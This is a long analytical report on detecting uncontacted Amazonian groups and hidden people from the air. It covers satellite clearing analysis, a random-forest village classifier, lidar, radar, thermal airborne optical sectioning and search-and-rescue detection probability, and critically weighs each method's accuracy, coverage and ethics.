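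Robert Walker, an anthropologist at the University of Missouri, and his colleague Marcus Hamilton first estimated a village's population from a satellite image in 2014. The image, taken in 2006 and available on Google Earth, showed four longhouses in a 3.8-hectare clearing. They compared the clearing with those of 71 contacted villages in Brazil and estimated that fewer than 40 people lived there. This was the village where the crew had seen nine people in 2011. Walker and Hamilton found from 2012 images that its inhabitants had moved.

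In their second 2014 study, Walker and colleagues bought images with 50-centimetre pixels of all five communities that flights had confirmed. They measured the gardens and houses and compared the cleared areas with Funai's population estimates. The 71 contacted villages roughly follow this curve:

- People = 3.04 × hectares<sup>0.694</sup>

The table applies the curve to the four communities that have population estimates. Village X is the one from the first study.

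| Village | Cleared area | Estimate from Funai's accounts | People per hectare | Predicted by the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3.8 ha | 60 | 16 | 8 |
| H | 30.9 ha | 300 | 10 | 33 |
| M | 17.7 ha | 100 | 6 | 22 |
| F2 | 3.3 ha | 50 | 15 | 7 |

The curve predicts far too few people in every case. If Funai's figures are right, isolated villagers live about ten times as densely as contacted ones. Their houses have about 2 m² of floor per person, compared with 17 m² in contacted villages. Walker and colleagues suggest that isolated people clear less land because they have few steel tools, depend more on hunting or fear attack if they spread out. They concede that Funai may have overestimated the populations, but doubt it was wrong by a factor of ten.

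The team concluded that isolated villages have about nine people per hectare and proposed using such densities to estimate populations where nobody has flown. However, the density comes from Funai's estimates, which are based largely on the kind of flights that Walker and Hamilton consider unreliable. Any error in those estimates carries over to the satellite method. The density also varies almost threefold among the four villages, so a 10-hectare clearing could have about 60 to 160 people.

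Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016), in *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, used this density to estimate the populations of eight groups whose clearings they had followed for 10 to 14 years. One group had about 50 hectares of clearings and perhaps 400 people, and was growing. The other seven each had fewer than 120 people and showed no sizable growth.

The 2016 study also indicates what coarser instruments miss. A deforestation map made from Landsat's 30-metre pixels showed about 14 percent less cleared land than sharp images did, and it may have missed some small clearings entirely. A fire sensor with pixels about a kilometre wide recorded 44 fires, all at the largest of the eight groups, although all eight burn clearings for their gardens. These figures do not measure how well satellites find unknown groups, because the researchers had already located all eight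 on sharp images.

### What the 2019 classifier separated

Walker and Hamilton next trained software to recognise uncontacted villages. They gave it 11 measurements for each of 25 uncontacted and 500 contacted villages, including the size of the clearing and the distances to towns and to the nearest night-time lights. Uncontacted villages tended to have smaller clearings and to be farther from towns and lights.

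The program was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each of its 1,000 trees sorted villages by a series of yes-or-no questions about the measurements. The researchers set 200 votes as the threshold for labeling a village uncontacted. They tested the program on each village after training it on the other 524.

In these tests, the program recognised all 25 uncontacted villages, a sensitivity (or recall) of 100 percent. Its specificity was 98 percent, meaning it correctly classified 98 percent of the contacted villages and mislabelled about ten as uncontacted. The abstract gives both results as "over 98%".

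The program earned these high scores in a test where it only had to sort known villages by type. The scores do not measure how well it can tell a village from empty forest, or what share of hidden villages it would find. Walker and Hamilton acknowledge that they did not design it to recognise landslides, trees blown down by wind or cleared riverbanks.

The perfect sensitivity is also uncertain because the test included only 25 villages. A program that detects 89 percent of villages on average would still find all 25 about once in 20 tries. The villages lie in five clusters, so most had neighbours in the training data that probably resembled them. The researchers also chose the voting threshold that gave the best result in the same tests.

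### Searching around the known villages

Walker and Hamilton then used the program to search for new villages. They divided the land within 100 kilometres of each of the five clusters into squares 2 kilometres wide. Natural clearings produced many false alarms, so they discarded every clearing smaller than half a hectare, which left 20. They could get sharp images of only eight.

- Five clearings were natural.
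- Two contained villages that people had abandoned years earlier.
- One contained a single longhouse and fresh clearings, and appeared to be inhabited.

The researchers give the precision as three out of eight, or 0.375. If only sites where people live now are counted, it was one out of eight. The sample is tiny, and nobody knows what the other 12 clearings contained. The search did find a village missing from the researchers' list, which is good evidence that satellites can reveal new gardening groups. But recall can't be estimated from this search, because there was no independent list of villages in the area.

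Discarding small clearings may also have excluded villages. One group in the 2016 study cleared an average of only 0.39 hectares a year, so the software could have missed it unless the group had cleared much more than usual in a single year.

### False alarms in empty forest

A specificity of 98 percent would be much less impressive in a search of mostly empty land. If a program with this specificity and a sensitivity of 98 percent examined a million empty cells and 100 cells with villages, it would on average flag 20,000 of the empty cells and 98 of the cells with villages.

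| Cells | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with a village | 98 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 empty | 20,000 | 980,000 |

The program finds nearly every village, but 20,000 of its 20,098 alarms are false. Its precision is 0.5 percent, so a searcher would have to check about 205 places for each village found.

This would still not hide the villages from a well-equipped searcher. Vantor's fleet would need at least seven hours to photograph 10,000 flagged places and at least 14 hours to photograph these. The two missed villages are the greater obstacle, because checking the flagged places would never reveal them.

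Walker and Hamilton's search also produced far fewer alarms than the hypothetical program. The size filter left only 20 clearings in the five circles, which contained about 39,000 squares if they did not overlap. At that rate, a forest of 6 million km² would yield about 760 clearings. The areas around known villages may not be typical, but false alarms seem manageable if the searcher accepts missing the smallest clearings.

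The University of Missouri reports that Walker's students now use computer-vision models to look for villages directly in the images. The students still have to mark training examples and separate true finds from false ones. The university doesn't report the models' recall or precision.

### Groups that move or disappear

Isolated groups sometimes move, so a village that has been located may have to be found again. In late 2014, an isolated group of Yanomami left the large communal house where they had been living. Funai and a Yanomami association feared a disaster because gold miners had invaded land nearby. Walker's team searched Landsat images, but a satellite fire alert finally led them to the group. In May 2016 they ordered a sharp image, which showed large new gardens and a house with 17 sections instead of 16. Funai and the association then organised a flight to confirm the find.

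The group had moved only 13 kilometres, but finding them took about a year and a half, even though the searchers knew where the group had lived, roughly how many people there were and what their house looked like. But the searchers were a small academic team, and a searcher who could order sharp pictures of all the surrounding forest would probably have found the group much sooner.

In December 2023, Walker and other researchers published a study that tracked this group and a much larger one by their gardens, fires and houses. The Yanomami had moved again and now had two communal houses with 23 sections in total. The larger group, which the researchers estimated at 500 to 1,000 people, had cleared 460 hectares since 2000. The area it cleared had grown by about 17 percent a year since 2015, and the number of fires by 14 percent a year since 2012.

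The population cannot have grown nearly as fast. At 17 percent a year, an area triples in seven years, while a population growing at 4 percent, which is fast for Amazonian peoples after contact, increases by about a third. Steel tools may explain part of the difference, because they let each person clear more forest. The images are good evidence that the group is doing well, but a poor measure of its size.

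Another village in the region had cleared a little land every year, including about 3 hectares in each of 2016 and 2017. For the next five years, the researchers saw no clearing or fire that would show where its people were. They may have died, moved in with another group or given up gardening. Satellite images of clearings cannot distinguish between these possibilities, so they cannot establish that nobody is left.

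### Contacted villages in Ecuador

Mapping is easier when researchers can talk to the people they are mapping. *Earth observation for settlement mapping of Amazonian indigenous populations to support SDG7* (Muro, Zurita-Arthos and colleagues, 2020) describes an effort to find out which Indigenous communities in the Ecuadorian Amazon lacked electricity and other basic services. The researchers located settlements with a series of Landsat images and sharper images from two of Planet's satellite fleets, then surveyed 49 communities on the ground.

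The number of buildings rose steadily with the area of cleared land, which accounted for about 80 percent of the variation between the surveyed communities. The team used this relationship to estimate the number of buildings elsewhere in the region and to project growth to 2030. Satellites can therefore map forest villages well enough for planning when gardens are visible and someone can check the results.

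The same calibration would fail for uncontacted villages. Walker's comparison with contacted villages in Brazil was wrong by a factor of up to nine, and nobody can visit uncontacted ones to correct the formula. The survey in Ecuador also tested how well clearings predict buildings, not whether the images showed every settlement.

### People who make no gardens

All of these satellite studies depend on clearings. Walker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the vast majority of Amazonian peoples, including isolated ones, are detectable because they clear and burn forest to grow food. The exceptions they gave were nomadic hunter-gatherers such as the Mashco Piro. More than 100 Mashco Piro camped near a Peruvian community in 2013, but the evidence for them has come from chance encounters and temporary huts rather than from satellites or flights. In Brazil, Funai follows them through the signs they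 leave and their Manchineri neighbours, according to A Gazeta do Acre (2024).

The Kawahiva whom Candor filmed were also on the move. A closed canopy can hide a small camp from optical satellites, and none of the studies of uncontacted groups described here used lidar or thermal cameras.

Such groups usually become visible through encounters like one in Brazil in November 2026, when isolated Awá, who live by hunting and gathering, walked up to a Guajajara village, accepted food and soon returned to the forest. The Guajajara filmed them on their phones. dnoticias.pt's *Brasil monta sala de crise após contacto de indígenas isolados* (2026) puts the group at 15 people and describes the encounter as the first such contact in 50 years. Diario de Pernambuco's *Indígenas isolados há décadas aparecem em aldeia no MA pela 1ª vez* (2026) gives about 20 people and reports that villagers had recently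 been seeing the Awá more often. Although the neighbours knew the Awá were there, the second eyewitness count is a third higher than the first.

Some gardening groups could become equally hard to detect. Walker and colleagues noted in 2016 that outside pressure may force people to give up their gardens and live by hunting and gathering, as probably happened to the Mashco Piro. They think only small groups usually do this, so the effect on the researchers' population estimates would not be large.

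Small groups matter more in the dispute about extinction. At the average of about 50 people per group, 100 undetected groups would be enough to keep the total population above the forecasters' threshold of 5,000. Nobody knows whether that many groups live without visible gardens. The satellite studies cannot show whether they do, because they began with villages that people had already seen from above.

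### Protection and exposure

Monitoring uncontacted groups can save lives. Survival says that disease typically kills more than 80 percent of newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon, and that logging threatens nearly 65 percent of all uncontacted groups. One of the villages Walker studied was 30 kilometres from a new road. Officials who know roughly where a group lives can put a guard post between it and the loggers, and have evidence to rebut politicians who deny that anyone is there.

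People who mean harm, or who unintentionally bring infection, can use the same information. Walker and colleagues withhold the locations because missionaries, adventurers, loggers and drug traffickers have sought out isolated people before. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Protecting the World's Last Isolated Communities From Above*, Walker accepts that somebody might still exploit his data, and the anthropologist Glenn Shepard worries about an unscrupulous television producer. The Brazilian and Peruvian governments also use satellite images but keep the findings secret. This protects the villages but makes it harder for campaigners to check whether the governments are protecting them.

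Researchers also disagree about what to do with the results. In 2016, Walker and colleagues argued that groups too small to survive alone need contact, provided that doctors, translators and long-term care are ready. They point out that deaths from epidemics after contact have fallen over the past century. Priscilla Oliveira of Survival disagrees in Superinteressante's *Por que o Brasil não faz contato com povos indígenas isolados?*, recalling that half of a people commonly died within a year of contact, even when expeditions brought doctors and medicine. Penti Baihua, whose Waorani community in Ecuador has lived through contact, told Survival that his uncontacted relatives were better off staying in the forest.

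The case for contacting small groups depends heavily on satellite estimates. A group that hunts more and gardens less looks smaller than it is, so an error in the estimated number of people per hectare could lead a government to intervene unnecessarily. That is a strong reason to treat these figures as rough until other evidence supports them.

Uncontacted people cannot consent to being observed. Satellites do not frighten them as aircraft do, and neighbours can often keep watch without publishing anything. Guajajara patrols guard the forest they share with the Awá, and had avoided approaching the Awá before the encounter in 2026. Afterwards, the reserve was off limits to outside organisations and even the authorities, at the request of chiefs and residents, because any visitor might carry a disease.

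## Experiments in seeing through forest canopy

The researchers who monitored uncontacted groups in Amazonia relied on clearings, because an ordinary camera above closed forest records only treetops. Others have tried to detect what lies under the trees with laser pulses (lidar), long-wavelength radar and thermal cameras that pick up body heat. Although they were not looking for isolated peoples, their results help to measure how much a forest hides from an aircraft. Archaeologists flew the lidar surveys to map ruins, and the thermal experiments used volunteers lying on the ground in Austrian woods.

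### How many laser pulses reach the ground

Between 2012 and 2016, archaeologists surveyed 147 km² of rainforest in Mosquitia, a region of eastern Honduras. *Identifying Ancient Settlement Patterns through LiDAR in the Mosquitia Region of Honduras* gives the settings they chose for thick canopy. The aircraft flew 600 metres above the ground at 60 metres a second and fired 125,000 laser pulses a second, each lighting a spot about half a metre wide. One pulse could produce several echoes as it passed through the leaves. The crew scanned every square metre from four angles, because ground hidden from one angle may be visible from another. They also tried firing faster, but each pulse then carried less energy and fewer detectable echoes came back from the ground.

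According to *Integrating remote datasets to identify precontact architecture and settlement patterns*, 2.9 billion pulses produced 4.5 billion echoes, and software classified 87 million of the echoes (1.9 percent) as coming from the ground. That is about three ground echoes per 100 pulses, or 0.59 per square metre of forest.

The share of laser pulses that reach the ground depends heavily on the vegetation. *Archaeological application of airborne LiDAR to examine social changes* describes a survey of 400 km² around Ceibal, an ancient Maya city in Guatemala. With 15 to 19 pulses per square metre, the survey recorded between 0.56 and 12.79 ground points per square metre. Test flights over the centre of the site used 51 to 72 pulses per square metre, and even the densest vegetation there gave 2.84 ground points per square metre. Using more pulses therefore helps to map the ground under dense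 vegetation, but it requires more flying.

The density needed depends on the target. The table shows how many echoes would come from a 5-by-10-metre earthen house platform and a 3-by-3-metre shelter, assuming that about as many pulses reach a low roof as reach the ground.

| Ground points per m² | Echoes from the platform | Echoes from the shelter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.59 (Honduran average) | 30 | 5 |
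| 2.84 (lowest on the Ceibal test flights) | 142 | 26 |

Thirty points are enough to show a raised rectangle if the platform stands well above level ground. With only five, the platform would be hard to distinguish from a tree stump or an error in the filter that separates ground from plants.

### Why ruins are easier to find than huts

These densities have been high enough for major archaeological discoveries. In one of the Honduran survey areas, archaeologists combined the lidar maps with fieldwork and identified 19 sites, including a large one with monumental buildings and terraces. Prümers, Jaimes Betancourt and colleagues (2022), in *Lidar reveals pre-Hispanic low-density urbanism in the Bolivian Amazon*, report two settlements of 147 and 315 hectares, built by the Casarabe culture between about AD 500 and 1400. Both belonged to a dense network of settlements of four sizes in the culture's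 area, which covers about 4,500 km² of mixed savannah and forest.

A living group in a few thatched shelters is much harder to find. Earthworks are large and made of soil, so they remain in the map after software has removed the trees. A thatched roof is made of leaves and poles and stands above the ground, so the same software is likely to remove it too. The Ceibal team's ground model leaves out vegetation and buildings by design. A searcher could go back to the unfiltered echoes, but at the Honduran density, five echoes from a roof two metres high would look much like five from a shrub. The archaeological surveys are therefore weak evidence about whether present-day camps can be found, although they are good evidence that forest does not conceal old towns.

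In *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion*, Jain and Kothari (2026) aimed a lidar scanner on a tripod at a small white foam board behind about 30 centimetres of leaves. The scanner recorded 29 million points in nine minutes, but they could not reliably separate the board from the leaves. When they scanned through a canopy from a raised position, they got too few echoes from below it to recognise objects. An airborne survey would probably do better, because a moving scanner can use gaps in the leaves that a fixed one misses. Jain and Kothari accept that other configurations might work.

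Aircraft have surveyed only a small part of the world's forest this densely. The Honduran and Ceibal surveys together cover 547 km², about one ten-thousandth the size of the Amazon rainforest (roughly 6 million km²).

Satellites cannot easily fill the gap. The International Space Station orbits at about 400 kilometres, nearly 670 times as high as the Honduran survey flew. The echo reaching a mirror of a given size weakens with the square of the distance, so it would be about 440,000 times fainter from that height. A larger mirror and stronger pulses make up for this, but the laser can then fire only a limited number of pulses while the ground passes beneath it at 7 kilometres a second. GEDI, a lidar that NASA sent to the station in 2018, therefore measures separate spots about 25 metres wide and 60 metres apart along each track, with wider gaps between tracks. These samples are useful for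 estimating the height of a forest, but they would miss most camps, and if a spot did contain a hut, its echo would be mixed with those of the trees around it.

### Long radar waves and small huts

Radar can cover far more ground, and long waves pass through leaves that stop ICEYE's 3-centimetre waves. A radio wave scatters strongly from objects about as long as itself. Scattering from much smaller objects is weak and falls with the fourth power of the wavelength, so a small leaf scatters about 70 times less of a 70-centimetre wave than of a 24-centimetre one. Most of the long wave reaches the large branches, trunks and ground.

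A hut under the canopy can still be hard to detect with long radar waves. Waves that pass through the canopy's leaves also pass through a thatched roof, and the poles that hold up the roof resemble the tree trunks around it. A trunk and the ground form a right angle that reflects the waves straight back, as a wall and the ground do, so a forest already produces thousands of bright echoes like those that reveal buildings in open country.

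Long waves also tend to give coarse pictures. ESA's Biomass satellite, launched in April 2025 to estimate how much wood forests contain, uses waves of about 70 centimetres. How finely a radar separates objects at different distances depends on its bandwidth, the range of frequencies it transmits:

- Smallest separation along the beam = speed of light / (2 × bandwidth)

The Biomass satellite's radar is allowed only 6 megahertz of bandwidth because other users need the neighbouring frequencies. This limits its resolution to 25 metres along the slanting beam, or about 60 metres on level ground. A square 60 metres wide has a hundred times the area of a hut 6 metres wide.

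NISAR, a joint American and Indian satellite launched in July 2025, carries a radar with a 24-centimetre wavelength that resolves details of roughly 3 to 10 metres, depending on the operating mode. A 6-metre hut would fill about four pixels at the finest setting and a third of one at the coarsest. Waves this short lose more strength in the canopy than longer ones, and speckle could easily hide a signal that small. NISAR should be more useful for detecting a new garden through cloud, since a one-hectare clearing fills at least a hundred pixels.

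There has been little testing on real settlements. A project that preceded the lidar survey of Mosquitia tried to see through the same canopy with satellite radar. It had some success, but its low-resolution images showed no unambiguous sign of ruins, let alone huts. The project used older satellites than Biomass and NISAR, so its results do not show what the newer ones can detect. Jain and Kothari consider radar's cost, complexity and large antenna serious obstacles to using it on drones.

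### Heat behind the leaves

A thermal camera detects the person instead of the building. The cameras in the Austrian experiments recorded wavelengths of about 7 to 14 thousandths of a millimetre. Leaves emit radiation at these wavelengths and block it from below, so heat from a person under the canopy reaches the camera only through gaps. The person often appears as a few scattered warm pixels with no recognisable shape.

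Sunlight makes matters worse. In direct sun, branches and treetops can produce signals similar to those of a human body, so simply selecting the warmest pixels does not work. Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber (2020), in *Search and Rescue with Airborne Optical Sectioning*, got around both problems by combining hundreds of pictures of the same place. Their method, usually shortened to AOS, works like this:

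1. A drone flies back and forth over a square 30 metres wide, taking a thermal and a colour picture every metre.
2. Software matches details in the colour pictures to work out exactly where the camera was each time.
3. It projects all the thermal pictures onto the ground and averages the values that fall on the same spot.
4. A detection network searches the averaged picture for human shapes.

The averaging works because a person on the ground stays in the same place in every projected picture, while a branch appears to shift as the drone moves. For a branch at height *o*, a drone at height *h* and a square of width *a*, the branch is smeared over this distance:

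- Blur = *o* × *a* / (*h* − *o*)

When the drone is 35 metres up, a twig 2 metres above the ground blurs across 1.8 metres, and a branch 10 metres above the ground blurs across 12 metres. The higher branches almost disappear, but low undergrowth remains fairly distinct.

Leaves still weaken the signal. If they block 80 percent of the lines of sight to a person who is 10 degrees warmer than everything else, the person appears only 2 degrees warmer in the average. A person hidden from every camera position does not appear in it.

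### What the 2020 flights found

The team made 18 flights near Linz, 12 over forest and six over a meadow to collect training pictures. Each forest flight covered at most 900 m², so together they covered at most about 1.1 hectares, counting some patches twice. The volunteers lay on the ground, mostly still, like ill or injured people.

The test used ten of the forest flights, which contained 57 people, counting repeat appearances. The program found 53 of them and made two false finds, one of which was a dog, for a recall of 93 percent and a precision of 96 percent. On single thermal pictures, a program trained for them reached a recall of only 50 percent and a precision of 25 percent.

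The results differed between types of forest.

| Forest | People present | People found |
|---|---|---|
| Conifer | 23 | 23 |
| Broadleaf | 22 | 21 |
| Mixed | 12 | 9 |

The program missed a quarter of the people in mixed forest, which matters more to a searcher than the overall average. The broadleaf flights with people took place on 24 October and 20 November, when many Austrian trees are losing their leaves, so their results are weak evidence of how well the program would find people in the same forest in summer.

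The 93 percent also comes from the best of four ways of processing the pictures. Schedl and colleagues enhanced the contrast of the training pictures, the test pictures, both or neither, and the number of people found ranged from 33 to 53. They report all four results, but choosing the best one by its test score makes the method look somewhat better than it would in a new forest.

### A drone that searches by itself

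Scanning 900 m² took about ten minutes, and matching the 300 pictures on a computer took another 24 minutes. The same team simplified the method in *An autonomous drone for search and rescue in forests* (Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber, 2021). They combined about 30 pictures taken along a straight line instead of 300 taken over a square, and relied on the drone's own position sensors. The averaged pictures were blurrier, but a network trained on similar pictures recognised people in them about as well. A small computer on the drone did all the processing during the flight.

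In 17 field experiments, the drone found 38 of 42 hidden people. On eight flights along fixed routes, it found 30 of 34 and raised one false alert in about 6 hectares. Mixed forest was again the most difficult, with three of the four misses. On the other nine flights, the drone could change its route. When the network detected even a weak sign of a person, the drone flew over the spot again at right angles to its first pass. It found all eight people this way and raised no false alerts. Without the second pass, it would have missed two people and reported two who were not there.

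The recall of 38 out of 42, or 90 percent, is impressive for people under trees but far below the 99.4 percent a searcher would need in the pandemic scenario. If each search had an independent 9.5 percent chance of missing a person, two searches would miss 0.9 percent of people and three would miss 0.09 percent. In practice, every search would probably miss a person under an unusually thick tree.

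### Tests of the method's limits

All these flights took place between October and April, because the method needs a measurable temperature difference between people and their surroundings. Schedl and colleagues expect it to work in warm conditions if the camera can still register a difference. Nobody tested this in the tropics. The canopy formula used for night lights implies that about 8 percent of lines of sight would get through a rainforest. A person 8 degrees warmer than the forest floor would then appear about 0.6 degrees warmer. A good camera can register that difference, but the temperature of leaves and soil may vary by as much.

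People also need to stay still. Recording 30 pictures took 30 seconds, and someone walking at a metre a second would be blurred over 30 metres. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, consider AOS the strongest published approach for people under canopy, but note that its 2021 field trial did not test heights of 100 metres and above, warm weather or larger areas per flight. The volunteers lay in the open air below the trees. Thatch blocks heat as leaves do, and an intact roof has no gaps, so extra camera angles would not reveal someone asleep inside a hut.

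Colour cameras are cheaper and sharper than thermal ones. Sheffer, Pinchover and colleagues (2026), in *Under-Canopy Terrain Reconstruction in Dense Forests Using RGB Imaging*, used the colour pictures from the 2020 flights to train a neural network that models the forest in three dimensions, with a colour and a density for each point. Software can then produce images of the forest without anything above a chosen height. An object detector found 34 people in these images and made 18 false detections.

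Sheffer and colleagues scored the method only on people who were at least partly visible in the reconstruction. By the original counts, 55 people were present in the scenes they used, so the 34 found were only 62 percent of the total. Only one of the 34 was in the two mixed-forest scenes, where 12 people were lying. The method also needs many pictures. When the researchers removed a quarter of them, the number of people found fell to 20 and false finds rose to 47. The method works best in soft, overcast light and cannot work at night, when thermal contrast is often better.

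These later works include little further testing of AOS in real forests. Jain and Kothari tried it only on computer-generated trees, where camera positions were exact and no wind moved the leaves. *ForestPersons* (2026) argues that views from above often miss people under canopy, and provides over 96,000 pictures taken at ground level or low altitude to train small drones that fly beneath the trees. Such a drone can see only a short distance through trunks and undergrowth, so it would cover ground slowly.

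### Faster flights over a German forest

Photographing a forest from an aeroplane is much quicker than scanning it with a low-flying drone. In April 2025, a murder suspect was thought to have fled into a 60 km² forest near the German village of Weitefeld, and more than a thousand police officers failed to find him. *An aerial color image anomaly dataset for search missions* (Nathan, Gessner and colleagues, 2026) describes photographs of 25 km² of the area, taken from a motor glider about 300 metres up, with pixels 4 centimetres wide. The team includes Bimber, who helped develop AOS, but this search used individual colour photographs.

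Some 160 volunteers looked through 10,659 pictures of the 10 km² that police considered most important. They marked 405 unusual things, and police checked 238 of them on the ground without finding the suspect. The finds included tents, sheds, tarpaulins and an old barrel full of soil. Small objects and makeshift shelters can evidently be seen through gaps in a European forest, at least by people who look carefully. Nobody made an independent list of what was in the forest, so we don't know what share of the objects the volunteers found.

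Software did much worse than the volunteers. Detectors based on neural networks found under 30 percent of the marked objects, and less than 3.5 percent of the pixels they flagged were correct. Detectors that looked for unusual colours found nearly all the objects, but less than 0.75 percent of what they flagged was correct. The neural networks had not been adjusted for forest pictures, so Nathan and colleagues expect that some could improve. However, a detector that the team trained on the forest pictures also failed.

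The suspect's body turned up in August, about 200 metres beyond the end of the planned flight. He had died inside an underground concrete pipe, and heavy rain later washed his body out. The failed search is therefore poor evidence about seeing through canopy, since no camera would have shown him through soil and concrete.

### Hours of flying

The methods differ widely in how much ground they cover. The 2021 drone recorded a strip 30 metres wide at 1 metre a second, or 0.11 km² an hour. The team reported early signs that faster electronics would let it fly at 4 to 10 metres a second. The glider took ten pictures a second, so its 30,454 pictures amount to about 51 minutes of photography.

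| Method | Area an hour | Hours for 6 million km² |
|---|---|---|
| AOS over squares (2020) | 0.0054 km² | 1.1 billion |
| AOS along lines (2021) | 0.11 km² | 56 million |
| AOS along lines at 10 metres a second | 1.1 km² | 5.6 million |
| Lidar in Honduras | 4.6 km² | 1.3 million |
| Colour pictures in Germany | 30 km² | 200,000 |

The lidar figure includes travel to the survey areas, which is a large part of the work in remote country. The laser was on for only 8.4 of the 32.1 flight hours. The other figures leave out travel, turns and battery changes, so their real totals would be higher.

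The 2021 drone would have needed about 560 hours, or nearly 1,700 flights of 20 minutes, to cover even the forest at Weitefeld. Vantor's satellites cover ground more than a million times as fast, but their images of the forest would show mostly leaves.

A fleet of ten thousand drones flying eight hours a day could cover 6 million km² in almost two years at the tested speed, or in about ten weeks at 10 metres a second. It would need bases, and fuel or batteries, throughout the forest. Schedl and colleagues note that drones with combustion engines can fly for up to six hours, which would make the distances more manageable. False alerts would also need checking. One in 6 hectares corresponds to 100 million over the whole forest. That estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single false alert, and a second pass should remove many of them.

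Searching only part of the forest would reduce the work in proportion. The tested drone would need 560,000 hours to search one percent of it, and a thousand drones flying eight hours a day would need 70 days. This helps only if the searcher has good reason to think that people are in that one percent. People who keep moving may also walk from an unsearched area into one the drones have already searched.

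## Finding one lost person with drones and thermal cameras

The volunteers in the Austrian woods lay on plots that the researchers had chosen in advance. A rescue team looking for a lost hiker may be searching the wrong valley, so it has to consider both how well it can search a place and how likely the hiker is to be there, and rescuers have a formula for combining the two. Trials, police records and news reports give some idea of how drone searches turn out.

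### The detection formula

The mathematics comes from US Navy analysts who worked out how to search for submarines in the Second World War. It starts with the sweep width, which measures how well a searcher detects a certain kind of object in certain conditions. A drone camera that detects half of the people within 50 metres on either side of its path, and nobody farther away, has a sweep width of 50 metres, because it finds as many people as a perfect camera covering a strip 50 metres wide.

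- Coverage (*C*) = sweep width × track length / area
- Probability of detection = 1 − e<sup>−*C*</sup>

The second line assumes that the tracks fall at random. If the track consists of *n* short pieces scattered over the area, each piece has a *C*/*n* chance of revealing the person. The probability that they all miss is (1 − *C*/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which approaches e<sup>−*C*</sup> as the pieces get shorter. Evenly spaced tracks overlap less, so they can have a better chance of finding the person than the formula gives.

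According to Integrated Publishing's *Search and Rescue Fundamentals*, the result holds only if the person is in the searched area. To get the overall chance of success, planners multiply this result by the chance that the person is there. The table uses a sweep width of 50 metres, an area of 1 km² and an 80 percent chance that the person is inside it.

| Track flown | Coverage | Chance if the person is there | Overall chance |
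|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.5 | 39% | 31% |
| 20 km | 1 | 63% | 51% |
| 40 km | 2 | 86% | 69% |
| 60 km | 3 | 95% | 76% |
| 100 km | 5 | 99.3% | 79% |

The first 20 kilometres of flying raise the overall chance of finding the person by 51 percentage points, and the next 20 add only 18. The overall chance can't exceed 80 percent, the initial chance that the person is in the area. If the team finds nobody after 40 kilometres, the chance that the person is there falls to 35 percent, and the team should probably look elsewhere.

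The figure of 80 percent is a judgement. *Search Probability Theory*, a set of training slides from the international mountain rescue commission (ICAR), shows planners how to combine several scenarios into one estimate. They might think there is a 70 percent chance that a hiker got lost on the trail and a 30 percent chance that he left by another route. If the probability that he is in the area is 90 percent in the first scenario and 20 percent in the second, the overall probability that he is there is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69 percent.

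*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) distinguishes between the real chance of success and the chance planners calculate from such judgements. It also proves that, for a target that stays still, the real chance under an optimal plan approaches 1 as the search time grows without limit. In practice this requires a sweep width above zero everywhere the person might be, so flying for longer would not have revealed the suspect in the concrete pipe at Weitefeld.

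### What rescuers know about sweep width

Sweep width on land depends on vegetation, light and the object, so researchers measure it by placing objects along a route and recording which ones searchers notice. *Sweep Width Estimation for Ground Search and Rescue* describes the first practical, field-tested method, which was tested with volunteer searchers. *Use of the Visual Range of Detection to Estimate Effective Sweep Width* (Chiacchia, Frost and colleagues, 2014) drew on ten experiments in North America and found that the distance at which an object becomes visible predicts its sweep width well enough for planners to skip the full experiment.

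Nilsen's *Norwegian Police Drone Search Techniques in SAR Operations* describes one of the more systematic methods for searching with drones. The drone flies 100 metres above the ground, and each thermal pixel covers about 9 centimetres, so an adult lying down is 18 to 22 pixels long. The camera records a strip 60 metres wide. It points slightly forward, so it records each spot at angles from oblique to vertical as the drone passes. In open country, the pilot flies parallel tracks 50 metres apart. Over dense vegetation, the drone may cover the same ground four times from different directions to reveal areas that trees hid on the first pass.

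At the recommended speeds of 2 to 5 metres a second, one pass covers at most 0.9 km² an hour. Four passes at the slowest speed cover about 0.1 km² an hour, much the same as the Austrian drone that combined 30 pictures to see through leaves. To achieve a sweep width of 50 metres, the pilot would have to notice five out of six people in the 60-metre strip. Nobody knows whether pilots do that well, because, as Nilsen acknowledges, the police have not measured how likely these patterns are to detect someone in different terrain and thermal conditions.

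### When body heat does not show

A thermal camera measures surface temperature, and a person's skin can be much colder than the inside of their body. Nilsen gives a range of 0 to 38 °C for exposed skin. Heavy clothing, a sleeping bag or a shelter hides much of the body's heat, and a dead body cools to the temperature of the ground.

The temperature of the surroundings also changes with the weather and the hour. On a cool night after a sunny day, rocks and trees release stored heat and fill the image with warm patches. A pilot commenting on a drone trial in AOPA's *Drone study reveals potential and limits* says a thermal camera is often the wrong choice on a hot day for a similar reason. Searching late on a cold night would therefore usually be better than searching in the evening, because the rocks have had longer to cool.

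Dense vegetation is a problem at any hour. *Thermal imaging or scanning*, from Britain's National Fire Chiefs Council (NFCC), lists it as a limit on the method, along with hypothermia and people being in water. Water blocks thermal radiation, but a swimmer's head can stand out because no plants surround it.

This advice comes from experience and does not include counts of people found and missed under each condition, so it can't show how much a warm evening or a thick jacket lowers the sweep width.

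### Trials against ground teams

In *Drone Efficacy Study*, Eyerman, Crispino and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 52 rescuers in Ireland and Wales to teams with or without a drone. Each team had an hour to find a yellow and black rescue suit placed in hilly country, for instance at the foot of a cliff.

| | With a drone | Without a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 30 | 20 |
| Suit located | 23 (77%) | 17 (85%) |
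| Median time | 14 minutes 15 seconds | 19 minutes 48 seconds |

The drone teams failed more often, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45). The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 15 percentage points in the drone teams' favour to 29 against them. This range is probably too narrow, because only 13 teams carried out the 50 searches and each team's results depend on the same people. In 19 paired searches, the drone teams were 191 seconds faster on average, but Eyerman and colleagues caution that times varied too much to generalise.

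DJI, a drone maker, was a partner in the study, so any bias would probably have favored drones, but the result was modest. Teams reported many false finds, flat batteries and trouble seeing the suit in bright sunlight. The trial did not test thermal detection, because the empty suit gave off no body heat and no team brought a thermal camera.

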